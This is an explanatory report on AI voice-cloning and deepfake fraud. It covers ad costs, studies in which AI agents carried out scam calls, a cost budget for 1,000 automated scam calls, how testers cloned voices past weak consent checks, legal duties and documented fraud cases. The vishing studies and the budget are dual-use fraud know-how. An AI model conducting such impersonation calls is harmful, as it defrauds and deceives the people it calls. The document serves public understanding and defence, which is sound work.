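At the firm's own figure of 16p each, the video alone for 1,200 clips would cost £192, more than the £100 in its headline claim. Even so, a person with a few hundred pounds could have made ten hours of fake footage.

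### What the Starmer advertisements cost to show

The $104 in the budget comes from a real fraud. Fenimore Harper's *43% of Meta Ads about Starmer Contain Harmful Financial Disinformation* (2024) examined 595 advertisements that mentioned Keir Starmer on Meta's platforms between 5 July and 5 August 2024, his first month as Britain's prime minister. Of these, 259 promoted a fraudulent cryptocurrency trading platform. Some contained a deepfake of Starmer offering viewers life-changing sums of money. In another, a deepfake of Prince William endorsed the scheme.

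The firm added up the spending estimates in Meta's public advertisement library, converting 14 currencies into pounds. The total was at most £21,025, though the report's summary gives £21,053. Three-quarters of it was in Thai baht and US dollars, and only £99 was in sterling. Cavaglieri later wrote in *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads*, an article for the British consumer organisation Which?, that the advertisers had spent "more than £21,000". But the firm's figure is a maximum, so they may have spent less.

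The maximum averages £81 for each of the 259 advertisements, or $104 at the exchange rate the firm used. The advertisements could have reached up to 891,834 people, but this figure may count some people more than once because it comes from Meta's estimates of how many times each advertisement appeared.

Making the deepfakes probably cost a tiny fraction of this. At the prices in Fenimore Harper's test, making a new 30-second clip for each of the 259 advertisements would have cost a total of about £45 in software, or 0.2% of the maximum spent on showing them. The real share may be smaller, because fraudsters can use one clip in many advertisements.

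An earlier campaign cost about as much per advertisement. Fenimore Harper found 143 advertisements with deepfakes of Starmer's predecessor, Rishi Sunak, in the month to 8 January 2024. DailyAI's *Deep fake video scams on Facebook feature UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2024) reports spending of about £12,929, or £90 per advertisement. Two campaigns cannot establish a trend, but they give no sign that the cost of advertising space fell along with the cost of making a deepfake. Meta sells space to both fraudulent and honest advertisers, and a cheaper deepfake does not lower the price of that space.

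### Studies of automated scam calls

In autumn 2024, researchers published two estimates of what an AI-run scam call costs. Neither used a voice clone, but both are useful because they include the cost of listening, deciding what to say and acting on the answers, which a voice clone does not do.

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested ViKing, a voice phishing ("vishing") system, on 240 paid volunteers. The volunteers played employees of an invented company and held made-up information, some of it secret. Each took three calls from ViKing, one of which tried to obtain a secret such as a password. A language model wrote ViKing's side of the conversation and a stock ElevenLabs voice spoke it. The team considered speech models that run on a user's own machine, but chose ElevenLabs for its balance of quality and speed.

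ViKing obtained the secret in 124 of 240 attempts (52%). It succeeded with 77% of volunteers who had no warning and 33% of those who had the strongest warning. The team estimated the cost at $0.39 per call, or between $0.50 and $1.16 per success, depending on how much warning the volunteers had. Speech made up 72% of the cost.

The $0.39 figure is a little too high because the calculation appears to apply the language model's output price to the amount of input text instead of the smaller amount of output text. The corrected cost is about $0.34 per call. OpenAI's bill for the experiment's 720 calls supports the correction. It averaged 4.6 cents per call, while the team's method implies 11.7 cents.

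The cost per success is harder to apply outside the experiment. The volunteers had agreed to take part, expected a call and gave away nothing of their own. A real scammer also reaches voicemail and people who hang up, and still has to turn a stolen password into money.

The second study, *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024), measured how well an AI could carry out a theft. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o model, equipped to talk and operate websites at the same time. A human tester played a credulous victim, so the study did not measure how well the AI could persuade anyone. The system attempted five types of scam five times each and succeeded in nine of the 25 attempts (36%). Many of the failures occurred because it misheard a username or password.

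Successful attempts cost less than $0.75 on average, ranging from $0.12 for a theft of cryptocurrency to $2.51 for a bank transfer, which took 26 actions on the bank's website. Most of the $2.51 was spent on having the model read the code of the bank's pages. These averages exclude failed attempts. The bank transfer worked only once in five attempts, so if each failure cost as much as the success, the total for one successful transfer was $12.55. The study shows that such calls were possible for a few dollars, but it included too few attempts to establish a reliable price.

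### A budget for 1,000 automated calls

The ViKing figures can be used to price the same calls in 2024 and 2026. ViKing's attempts to obtain a secret averaged 109 seconds and 1,397 characters of generated speech. A thousand such calls would contain about 30 hours of conversation and 1.4 million characters of generated speech.

The 2024 column below uses the prices that Figueiredo and colleagues paid, with the corrected figure for the language model. The 2026 column uses ElevenLabs' prices for a voice clone, fast speech and live transcription. The other prices come from LiveKit, whose platform runs AI voice agents.

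| Item, for 1,000 calls | 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice clone | None (stock voice) | $6 |
| Generated speech | $277 | $56 |
| Transcribing the other person | $11 | $7 |
| Language model | $25 | $3 |
| Running the system | Under $1 | $18 |
| Telephone charges | $32 | $18 |
| **Total** | **about $345** | **about $108** |

Generated speech accounts for $221 of the fall of about $237. The clone costs only $6, and would cost the same for 10,000 calls. Telephone charges differ partly because Twilio, the 2024 supplier, billed whole minutes, while the 2026 figure assumes billing by the second. The rates per minute were 1.4 cents in 2024 and 1 cent in 2026.

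Choosing other suppliers would change the 2026 total. LiveKit's example phone agent, which assumes cheaper speech, costs 4.79 cents a minute, or $87 for the same 1,000 calls, even though that includes a cent a minute for monitoring. LiveKit also lists speech from other companies at $30 and $50 per million characters, compared with $40 for ElevenLabs' fast model. ElevenLabs sells speech and transcription for live agents together at 8 cents a minute. With the language model, telephone charges and a month's cloning plan, that would bring the total to about $170.

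A recorded message is much cheaper because the software does not have to listen or reply. Generating a one-minute recording costs a few cents, and playing it to 1,000 people costs $10 at LiveKit's telephone rate. The 2024 calls that imitated President Biden were recorded messages.

### Contact lists, labour and moving the money

The budget for 1,000 calls is based on using the same voice for every call. One voice is enough when imitating a politician or a celebrity, but a family-emergency scam needs the voice of a relative. A thousand such calls would take 1,000 clones, each with its own reference recording and the telephone number of someone who knows that voice. ElevenLabs' $6 plan holds ten custom voices at a time. The cheapest standard plan with room for 1,000 costs $990 a month, though a user could delete old clones to make room for new ones.

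Finding the recordings and numbers would probably cost more than cloning the voices. If someone spent five minutes on each family, 1,000 families would take 83 hours, or $417 at a wage of $5 an hour. That is nearly four times the cost of the software and telephone calls in the budget above. Fraudsters might automate some of the search or buy the information. The cost of a contact list depends on how much information it must include about each person, and a fake message from a president requires only working telephone numbers.

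Advertisers avoid this cost because the platform finds the audience. Cavaglieri notes that Meta's system chooses advertisements to suit each user's interests, so people who click on one fraudulent advertisement may see more of them. The price of the advertising space includes this targeting, which is one reason to count the £81 per Starmer advertisement as the cost of finding victims as well as showing them a video.

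A deepfake advertisement can attract people to a fraud, but a person or a machine still has to talk to those who respond. The Starmer advertisements led to a page that asked for a name, telephone number and email address. Fraudsters then contacted people who filled it in, encouraged them to pay money into a fake trading account and often showed them invented profits.

AI can now do some of that talking for less per hour than most people earn. Excluding telephone charges, which a human caller would also incur, the 2024 budget comes to about $10 per hour of conversation. A call centre that paid its staff less than that would have saved no money by replacing them. At late-2026 prices, an hour of conversation costs about $3. A call centre also has to pay people while they dial and wait, which slightly favours the software, but a skilled fraudster may persuade more people.

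Fraudsters must also move the money from their victims' accounts to where banks and police cannot recover it. They may need accounts in other people's names and someone to withdraw or convert the funds. The cost of doing this depends mainly on how much they steal and how closely banks watch payments, so a drop in the price of generated speech from 20 cents a minute to 4 does not change it.

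## Who can use the tools, and how quickly did they spread?

Anyone with an email address, a payment card and up to a minute of recorded speech can clone a voice in a few minutes, without technical skill. Researchers cloned voices from a few seconds of audio in 2018, and free software did the same a year later, but cloning reached a mass audience only in 2023. Most people who could use these tools apparently have not. In a British survey published in 2024, 8% of adults said they had used deepfake software.

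### What a beginner needs

The quickest route is a hosted service that runs in a web browser. ElevenLabs asks for about a minute of speech to make an "instant" clone, which is ready in moments, according to Limebear's online guide *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*. On its upload screen, ElevenLabs suggests as little as ten seconds. Speechify, an American company best known for an app that reads text aloud, accepts clips of 5 to 60 seconds, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). The user then types what the clone should say.

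Most people have already published enough speech to serve as a reference recording. A short social media video is enough, and a voicemail greeting may be too. Steve Grobman, chief technology officer of the security firm McAfee, says in Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* that expecting everyone to erase their voice from the internet is not practical.

Better voice clones take longer to make. ElevenLabs' "professional" clone needs 30 minutes to three hours of clean recordings, and training the model then takes three to six hours. Talking video also takes a little more work. Fenimore Harper's first fake news clip in 2024 took 21 minutes. Rahul Sood of Pindrop, which sells fraud detection, told Axios in March 2025 that voice cloning was "far more mature" and more widely accessible than face cloning.

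Beginners find open-weight models harder to use, because they have to install the software and find a computer fast enough to run it. Some of that difficulty disappears when someone else hosts the model. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models online, also hosts web pages where visitors can try them in a browser. Live voice conversion remains the most demanding of these tools, because the computer has to keep up with the caller throughout the conversation.

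### The Consumer Reports test

Consumer Reports tested how hard it is to clone somebody else's voice with six products: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Brookman (2025) explained that the organisation chose companies that offered cloning free or cheaply and that differed in their safeguards. The sample therefore can't show what share of the market has weak safeguards.

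The testers took publicly available audio of a Consumer Reports employee and tried to clone the voice with each product. They succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. All four relied on the user's own statement, usually a ticked box, and had no technical way to check whether the employee had agreed.

Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement. Brookman told the senators that both Descript and Resemble AI made customers speak a specific phrase, but IT Brew and NBC Miami reported that Resemble AI required only that the audio be recorded live. The reporters are probably right, because they describe each company separately, while Brookman covers both in one sentence. IT Brew also reported that the testers got a clone from Resemble AI but did not find it a "compelling" impersonation.

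Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* counted four companies that failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC counted five with safeguards that were easy to get past, because it also included Resemble AI.

The testers also recorded what each company learned about its customers. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address, although Descript had the strongest check on the speaker's consent. ElevenLabs charged $5 and Resemble AI $1 to make a clone, so both received payment details that could help identify a user later, but ElevenLabs had no evidence of the speaker's consent.

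Consumer Reports questioned the companies in November 2024, and several defended their practices, according to Claburn, a reporter for The Register. ElevenLabs said it screens customers, tests users by voice and blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. It also said it was adding signed information about the origin of its audio. Resemble AI told NBC that it had "robust safeguards" against deepfakes and impersonation. Speechify never answered Consumer Reports' questions, according to the Consumer Federation of America.

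Some of the marketing undercut the policies. Claburn reports that PlayHT listed pranks among the uses of its voices, and that Speechify recommended prank calls in which the caller pretends to be someone else.

In May 2024, OPB's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* described tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which every clip from Speechify and PlayHT sounded plausible. Speechify banned cloning without consent but did not appear to enforce the ban, and PlayHT had no such rule.

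Both tests show that the products would copy a voice without permission. Neither measured how many customers do this, and Consumer Reports used only one employee's voice, so its results are weak evidence of how good the clones would be for other people.

### What the products require now

The table gives the most recent evidence for each product. The entries for Descript, Resemble AI and Lovo come from the Consumer Reports test and may be out of date.

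| Product | Check on the speaker's consent | Check on the customer | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, instant clone | User confirms having consent | Payment | November 2026 |
| ElevenLabs, professional clone | Software compares new recordings of the user with the reference recording | Payment | November 2026 |
| Speechify Studio | Tick-box and a prompt to read a script | Email address and a paid plan | July 2026 |
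| Speechify's service for developers | Speaker reads a phrase, and software checks the words and the voice | Developer account | September 2026 |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Name or email address | March 2025 |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | $1 payment | March 2025 |
| Lovo | Self-attestation | Name or email address | March 2025 |
| PlayHT | Service closed | Service closed | December 2025 |

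ElevenLabs' safeguards depend on the type of clone. Limebear's guide lists voice verification only for professional clones in its comparison, although its summary says ElevenLabs requires "explicit consent and voice verification before cloning". Customers can make a professional clone only of their own voice. If a company wants to use an actor's voice, the actor has to create the clone on her own account and share it, according to Fora Soft, a software developer. For an instant clone, which needs far less audio, a declaration is still enough.

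Assessments of voice cloning tools can quickly go out of date. For example, Meta bought PlayHT in July 2025 and the service shut down at the end of that year, according to ElevenLabs' *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*. Users lost their accounts and voice clones.

Speechify has changed the most, though perhaps not for all users. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, and law students at the University of California, Los Angeles tested Speechify Studio, a product for audio and video creators. They found that the script prompt did not work as a check on consent, so the tick-box was the only check left. They also cloned Joe Biden's voice from one of his speeches and had the clone deliver the message of the fake Biden calls that told New Hampshire voters in 2024 not to vote in the primary.

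Speechify also sells cloning to developers who build it into their own software. It used to accept a typed name and email address as evidence of consent, but now requires a recording. In August 2026 it began to refuse recordings in which the consenting voice differed from the voice in the sample, according to Speechify's *API* changelog. On 23 September it switched off the old method for all developers. The company gave less than its usual 12 months' notice because cloning without checking consent is "a safety liability", according to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*. Existing clones still work, including any that developers made under the old rules without the speaker's knowledge.

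These documents cover only the developer service, so Studio's weaknesses may remain. But they show that a company can introduce a real check within weeks, which makes it harder for its competitors to claim that the technology isn't ready.

### How the safeguards work

A consent check has to establish that a person agreed and that the voice in the reference recording is theirs. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) describes a simple version. A language model writes a sentence of about 20 words that names the cloning software and states the speaker's agreement. The speaker reads it into a microphone, a speech-recognition program transcribes it, and cloning starts only if the words match. The sentence is new each time, so an old interview is unlikely to contain it.

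Speechify's developer service also compares the voice reading the statement with the voice in the reference recording. Without this check, a customer could read the statement for somebody who knew nothing about it. The company has to choose how alike the two voices must be. If it requires a very close match, it will reject honest speakers who have a cold or a cheap microphone, but a looser requirement would let it accept strangers with similar voices.

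Hugging Face acknowledges that its method is not foolproof. Even when the voice matches, a recording cannot show whether somebody tricked or pressured the speaker into reading it, or which uses the speaker had in mind. For example, an actor might have agreed to narrate a training video but not to advertise cryptocurrency.

A list of blocked voices requires no cooperation from the speaker. Software compares each reference recording with the voices on the list and rejects any match. This can prevent someone from cloning a president's voice, but it doesn't stop family-emergency scams, because no company has a list of everybody's relatives.

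Some companies could also check the text that users enter, and Consumer Reports recommends filters that refuse phrases common in fraud. The Consumer Federation of America tested Speechify with scripts about an unpaid parcel fee, a boss who wants gift cards, a tax debt and a grandchild in jail, and the software read them all. Filters would catch the crudest scripts but would have trouble with ordinary sentences such as "I've had an accident and I need your help", which could also come from a radio play or a road safety campaign.

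Watermarks and signed metadata are used after the software has made the audio. A watermark is a faint pattern in the sound that a detector can find. Signed metadata is a record attached to the file that states where the audio came from. The metadata can help a newspaper or an advertising platform that receives the file, but it can't help someone who answers a phone call, because a call transmits only the sound.

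Tracing identifies a user after the event. ElevenLabs said in 2023 that it could link any audio it generated to a particular user, according to Tech Newsday. After voters received the fake Biden calls, ElevenLabs banned the account behind the clone within days. It already required a credit card for cloning, but Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) could not establish whether the company gave the card details to the authorities. The political consultant responsible for the calls was later fined $6 million.

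In 2023 ElevenLabs considered requiring payment, asking for identity documents and manually checking every request to clone a voice. It chose payment, the least demanding of these, and its instant clones still have no manual check. In July 2026 Speechify required manual approval for clones on one of its newer models, but customers without approval could still use its other models. Manual approval causes delay, which is a drawback for a service that promises a clone in seconds.

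### Why open-weight models escape these checks

Each of these safeguards depends on a company that controls access to the model, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computers do not go through such a company. The developer can include a consent check or a watermark in the software, and honest users may keep it, but the developer cannot force anyone to. Hugging Face offers its consent check as code that developers are free to copy, so it may be most useful to businesses that want to prove they acted properly.

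Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, acknowledged to Claburn that open-source cloning software complicates the problem, but she thought it still worthwhile to press American companies to do better. Many fraudsters will choose whatever is easiest, and Brookman told the senators that in the vast majority of the cases he described, they used commercial tools instead of building their own. Stricter hosted services would therefore make some extra work for them. But the head of research at the Center for Countering Digital Hate told OPB that a few vulnerable tools make all the others more vulnerable, which is a reason not to expect too much from this approach.

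### Legal duties on toolmakers

No federal statute in the United States specifically requires a voice-cloning company to check for consent. Most of the existing rules apply to the person who uses the clone. After the fake Biden calls, the Federal Communications Commission outlawed AI-generated voices in scam robocalls, a ban that applies to callers. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, banned the impersonation of governments and businesses. It then proposed extending the ban to the impersonation of individuals, but has not finished that rule. More than 75,000 people signed a Consumer Reports petition asking the FTC to resume the work, according to the organization's *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*.

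Campaigners argue that general consumer law already covers toolmakers. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The Consumer Federation of America applies this test to Speechify, arguing that fraud with cloned voices causes serious losses and that the people whose voices are copied are not customers and cannot prevent it. It also argues that a proper consent check would cost little and leave lawful uses intact.

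Speechify could reply that the fraudsters cause the injury, and that a general tool with many good uses does not become unfair just because some customers abuse it. The complaint's deception charge avoids part of that dispute because it concerns Speechify's own conduct. It alleges that the company presented a script prompt as a safeguard when the prompt verified nothing.

The federation also expects Speechify to invoke Section 230, the American law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. It argues that the law does not apply because Speechify's software produces the audio rather than just hosting it. The complaint, sent to the FTC and state attorneys general on 27 July 2026, is a request for an investigation and does not settle these questions.

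The nearest precedent is little help to campaigners. In September 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, arguing that it was unlawful just to supply a writing tool that could produce unlimited fake reviews. The commission set aside the resulting order in December 2025, after a change of administration.

Some states go further. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers companies that supply software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A company whose software also narrates audiobooks and corrects podcasts can argue that the software has a different primary purpose. A similar federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, was still before Congress in November 2026. Local law already seems to affect what companies sell, since Speechify now refuses cloning requests from some jurisdictions.

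Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. Open-source systems are not exempt from this requirement. The article does not require providers to get consent from the people whose voices or likenesses are cloned.

### From research paper to public use

For three abilities, the table shows the delay between the date of the paper and a release outside the laboratory. The releases are early and well known, but a delay would be shorter if there was an earlier, obscure release.

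| Ability | Early paper | Early open release | Early mass-market product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning a voice from seconds of speech | Google researchers, June 2018 | Real-Time-Voice-Cloning, June 2019 (12 months) | ElevenLabs, January 2023 (55 months) |
| Live conversion into any voice from a short sample | ALO-VC, June 2023 | Seed-VC, by November 2024 (17 months) | No firm date |
| Talking video of any person from a picture and a recording | *You Said That?*, Oxford researchers, May 2017 | Wav2Lip, August 2020 (39 months) | MyHeritage's LiveStory, March 2022 (58 months) |

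Free software for voice cloning and talking video came out years before a popular product did. Corentin Jemine, a student at the University of Liège in Belgium, rebuilt Google's cloning system for his thesis and published the code with trained models. People who could install it could clone a voice in 2019, but most people could not install it, and the copies were rough. ElevenLabs later released a product that needed no installation and sounded better, and people began abusing it within days. The early version used a one-minute clip to turn up to 2,500 characters of text into speech, according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities*.

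In 2017, Lyrebird, a Canadian company that Descript later bought, publicly released clips of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton saying things they had never said. Anyone who followed the field therefore had more than five years' notice of what happened in 2023.

The row on live conversion depends heavily on how "live" is defined. RVC, an open-source program released in 2023, could convert speech live, but it needed about ten minutes of the target's speech and had to be trained for each voice. Seed-VC removed the need for that training, but its delay of nearly half a second is much longer than that of the research systems. Brookman told the senators in May 2025 that scammers could already swap both face and voice in real time, and cited reports from the previous month.

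The delays do not get steadily shorter over time, and three abilities are too few to show a trend. The delays do suggest that a convenient website matters more to ordinary users than the first publication of the method. For a fraudster with technical skill, the date of the open release matters most.

### Models that companies withheld

Some large companies developed cloning software and decided not to release it to the public. Microsoft withheld VALL-E in 2023 and VALL-E 2 in 2024. It said people might misuse VALL-E 2 for "spoofing voice identification or impersonating a specific speaker", Claburn reports. OpenAI announced Voice Engine in March 2024 and said it needed a 15-second sample, but gave access only to a small group of partners and was still limiting access a year later. In April 2024 Microsoft also withheld VASA-1, which turns one photograph and a recording into a lifelike talking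 face.

| Withheld model | Announced | Comparable public release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E (Microsoft) | January 2023 | XTTS, open-weight, September 2023 | 8 months later |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | March 2024 | ElevenLabs, hosted, January 2023 | 14 months earlier |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | March 2024 | XTTS, open-weight, September 2023 | 6 months earlier |
| VASA-1 (Microsoft) | April 2024 | Hallo, open-weight, June 2024 | 2 months later |

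A released model is "comparable" here if it does the same job as the withheld model from a similar amount of material. Their quality may differ, and nobody can check this properly while the withheld model stays private. The table omits VALL-E 2 for that reason. The claim that it matched human speech is disputed, so there is no agreed standard for an equivalent to meet.

OpenAI's caution may have prevented some misuse, even though the public already had access to voice cloning. A cloning tool inside ChatGPT, with its hundreds of millions of users, would have reached many people who had never heard of ElevenLabs or XTTS. Microsoft's restraint with VALL-E delayed an open equivalent by at most a few months, because the VALL-E paper described the method well enough for others to work from.

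Releasing a model is also much harder to reverse than withholding one. Coqui, the German company behind XTTS, announced in January 2024 that it was closing, but people continued to download and use its model.

Companies can also sell controlled access to voice cloning instead of giving the models away or withholding them. Microsoft sells a "personal voice" service that records the speaker's consent, according to its documentation. Microsoft therefore judged cloning safe enough to sell with a consent check, but did not consider its research models safe enough to give away.

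### How many people use them?

Companies report large numbers of users but publish few figures on voice cloning. ElevenLabs said in June 2023, five months after its launch, that more than a million registered users had generated ten years of audio, or about 5.3 minutes each. Many had probably tried the service only once, and the audio total includes both cloned voices and the stock voices the company supplies. Speechify advertises more than 50 million users, but most presumably use it to listen to documents and articles.

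Interest in open-weight models is easier to measure than how much people use them. More than 50,000 people have bookmarked Jemine's cloning software on GitHub, the website where he published it. A bookmark takes one click and does not mean the person installed anything. Download counts can also exaggerate interest, since an automated system may fetch the same model thousands of times.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found nearly 35,000 image-generation models on public websites that were made to imitate particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, or about 430 times per model, and 96% of the models depicted women. The count shows that making and sharing likenesses of real people is a widespread hobby. It covers only still images, not voices, and does not show how many pictures people made or whether they published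 them.

Finished videos are clearer evidence of use. Brookman cites a 2023 analysis that found 244,625 videos on the main websites for deepfake pornography, uploaded over seven years. Of these, 113,000 (46%) appeared in 2023, 54% more than in the year before. But a small number of prolific makers could account for most of the uploads. Sexual deepfakes also don't need a cloned voice, so their growth is weak evidence of how many people clone voices.

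Surveys can reach people who never publish what they make. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, surveyed 1,403 British adults for *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), and 8% said they had used tools for making deepfakes. Across Britain, 8% would be roughly four million adults. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, giving a range of 6.6% to 9.4%.

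The 8% may overstate serious use, because some respondents probably counted a face-swapping app they tried once for fun. Others may not have admitted to making something shameful or illegal, which would make the figure too low. The question covered all kinds of deepfakes, so the share who had cloned a voice was probably smaller. Since the survey, prices have fallen and quality has improved.

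## How are cloned voices used to defraud people in calls?

Fraudsters use cloned voices to pose as a relative in trouble, a chief executive or a public official, and ask for money or access to an account. The clone usually speaks only briefly, and someone whose voice the victim has never heard does most of the persuading. The best-documented clone is of President Biden's voice, used in calls to New Hampshire voters in 2024, because the people who made it admitted it. In most calls to families, the only evidence of a clone is that the victim recognised the voice.

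### The course of a call

Telephone fraud is much older than voice cloning. A typical fraudulent call has five steps, and a cloned voice makes a large difference to only one of them.

| Step | Without a clone | What a clone changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | A telephone number, and perhaps the name of a relative or manager | The caller also needs a reference recording of someone the target knows |
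| The voice | A stranger who keeps it short | The voice can pass for one particular person |
| The pretext | An arrest, a kidnapping, a secret deal or an unpaid fine | Very little |
| The pressure | Urgency, threats and orders to tell nobody | Very little, because another person usually applies it |
| The payment | Cash, bank transfer, gift cards or cryptocurrency | Nothing |

Fraudsters can pose as a relative without cloning the relative's voice. In the traditional family-emergency scam, the caller says "Grandma, it's me", lets the victim supply a name, and blames tears, a bad line or a broken nose for sounding different. The "grandchild" then hands the phone to a supposed lawyer or police officer, whose voice the victim wouldn't know. In 2025, federal prosecutors in Vermont charged 25 Canadians over a scam of this kind that took more than $21 million from hundreds of older Americans, according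 to WBHM's *Dozens of Canadians are charged for scamming American grandparents*. The prosecutors did not mention cloned voices in their announcement.

A scammer who uses a cloned voice doesn't need excuses, and the clone may also make the victim less careful. Arshad describes research by Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor at the University of Cincinnati, who found that people are more inclined to believe a voice with a timbre like that of someone they know.

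People who work on fraud disagree about how much cloned voices matter. Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association told senators in July 2026 that AI is "industrializing" scams instead of replacing them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA's Benda shares policy recommendations for fighting AI-enabled scams* (2026). The Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) goes further and calls scams with deepfakes and cloned voices "far more convincing and effective" than traditional ones. Showing that would require comparing how often people pay when they hear a clone and when they don't. Individual cases can't provide this comparison because they rarely come to light unless the call worked or nearly did.

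### Relatives in trouble

Deborah Del Mastro, the Californian mother whose daughter's kidnapping was faked in May 2026, described the call in *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026), her written testimony for a Senate hearing. A man rang from an unknown number, said he had her daughter and asked whether she had panic attacks. Del Mastro then heard her daughter's voice, crying and apologising. The man said the daughter had witnessed a drug deal and his boss wanted $20,000.

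He kept Del Mastro on the line for five and a half hours. He told her to bring a phone charger, saying she would never see her daughter again if they lost contact, and demanded an explanation whenever she went quiet. These orders kept her from calling her daughter, who was at work and could have quickly exposed the fraud.

Del Mastro sent $2,000 to Mexico from a Walmart. The man said the transfer had failed and asked her to repeat it. She couldn't afford to, so he took another $500. Her husband, who had joined her, sent $1,700. About four hours into the call, Del Mastro heard her daughter's voice again, saying sadly, "I'm so sorry Mom, I love you". A second, harsher man then threatened them, and her husband sent a final $1,200.

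If the voice was a clone, it convinced Del Mastro at the start and renewed her fear shortly before the final payment, while the men did everything else in their own voices. Del Mastro does not describe her daughter answering any questions, so two short clips made in advance would have been enough.

### Why most family cases cannot be confirmed

The evidence that the voice in the Martinez case was cloned is Del Mastro's statement that "IT WAS HER VOICE". Arshad reports the use of AI as a fact, as does Quigley (2026) in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*, although Quigley also calls the voice "what Del Mastro believed was proof". Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) describes the AI as "suspected" in its headline, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1505* records only that the scammers "reportedly" used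 AI. None of these reports mentions a recording of the call or a forensic test. Police in Martinez were still investigating in October.

A parent's certainty that they heard their child is weak evidence that the caller used a cloned voice, because victims would be just as certain if there had been no clone. Suppose a gang plays the same recording of a stranger sobbing to 1,000 parents, and 1% believe they are hearing their own child. Ten parents will then go to the police, all sure they recognised the voice. If a second gang uses good clones and convinces 20%, 200 parents will tell the police the same story. An officer who interviews one victim can't tell which gang called, and the 990 parents who weren't fooled by the sobbing have little reason to report the call.

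The circumstances of the call make a mistake more likely. Telephone lines cut off the highest and lowest parts of a voice, and crying distorts much of the rest. The man's question about panic attacks led Del Mastro to expect her daughter to sound unlike herself. The second clip is somewhat better evidence, because a voice is easier to recognise in a sad sentence than in sobbing, but by then she had believed the story for four hours.

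Investigators could establish whether a caller used a cloned voice from a recording, a confession, the fraudster's computer or the records of the company whose software made the clone, but they seldom get any of these. Few people record their calls, the callers are often abroad, and they have other people collect the money in cash. Police can't request a cloning company's records until they know which company's software was used, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no such records.

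A voice clone is a plausible but unproven explanation of what Del Mastro heard. Cloning is so cheap and quick that fraudsters with a clip of the daughter from social media would have had little reason to hire an actress, but nobody has ruled out that they used one.

### Executives

Evidence is usually stronger when scammers impersonate executives than when they impersonate relatives, because companies keep better records than families and a company that loses millions can pay for an investigation. Much of that evidence stays private, however.

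The fraud against the engineering firm Arup in early 2024 is still the best-known example. A finance worker in Hong Kong received a message that he took for a phishing attempt. Arshad recounts that the worker put his doubts aside because the people on the video call that followed looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. They were all fake, and he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million.

Hong Kong police supplied the evidence that the call was a deepfake, and Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. A senior police officer said he believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos of the staff in advance and used AI to add voices. The fake colleagues gave orders but did not hold a real conversation. If he was right, the call was mainly a playback of prepared clips, which is much easier to produce than a live face swap.

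A more recent case involves a larger total, but no court has yet tested the evidence. On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. The prosecutors' announcement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "super intelligence" where news reports use "artificial intelligence". Police in Spain and Britain arrested the men between June and September, and the United States has asked for their extradition.

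Prosecutors allege that a group took more than $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). An employee would get an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential deal. The group then used AI to mimic the executive's voice, and sometimes face, on a phone or video call. The fake executive told the employee to contact a supposed lawyer at a major law firm, who gave instructions for transferring the money.

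ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that Soall mainly played British lawyers, using a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". As in the Martinez kidnapping, the familiar voice made the story believable and a stranger handled the money. An employee who knows the chief executive's voice might notice a poor imitation, but has nothing to compare an unfamiliar lawyer's voice with.

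The only evidence that the group used clones is the prosecutors' allegation. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that their announcement does not name the software or explain how the imitation worked. A trial could produce recordings or the contents of seized computers. Outsiders could then examine the clone itself, which has been possible in few large frauds.

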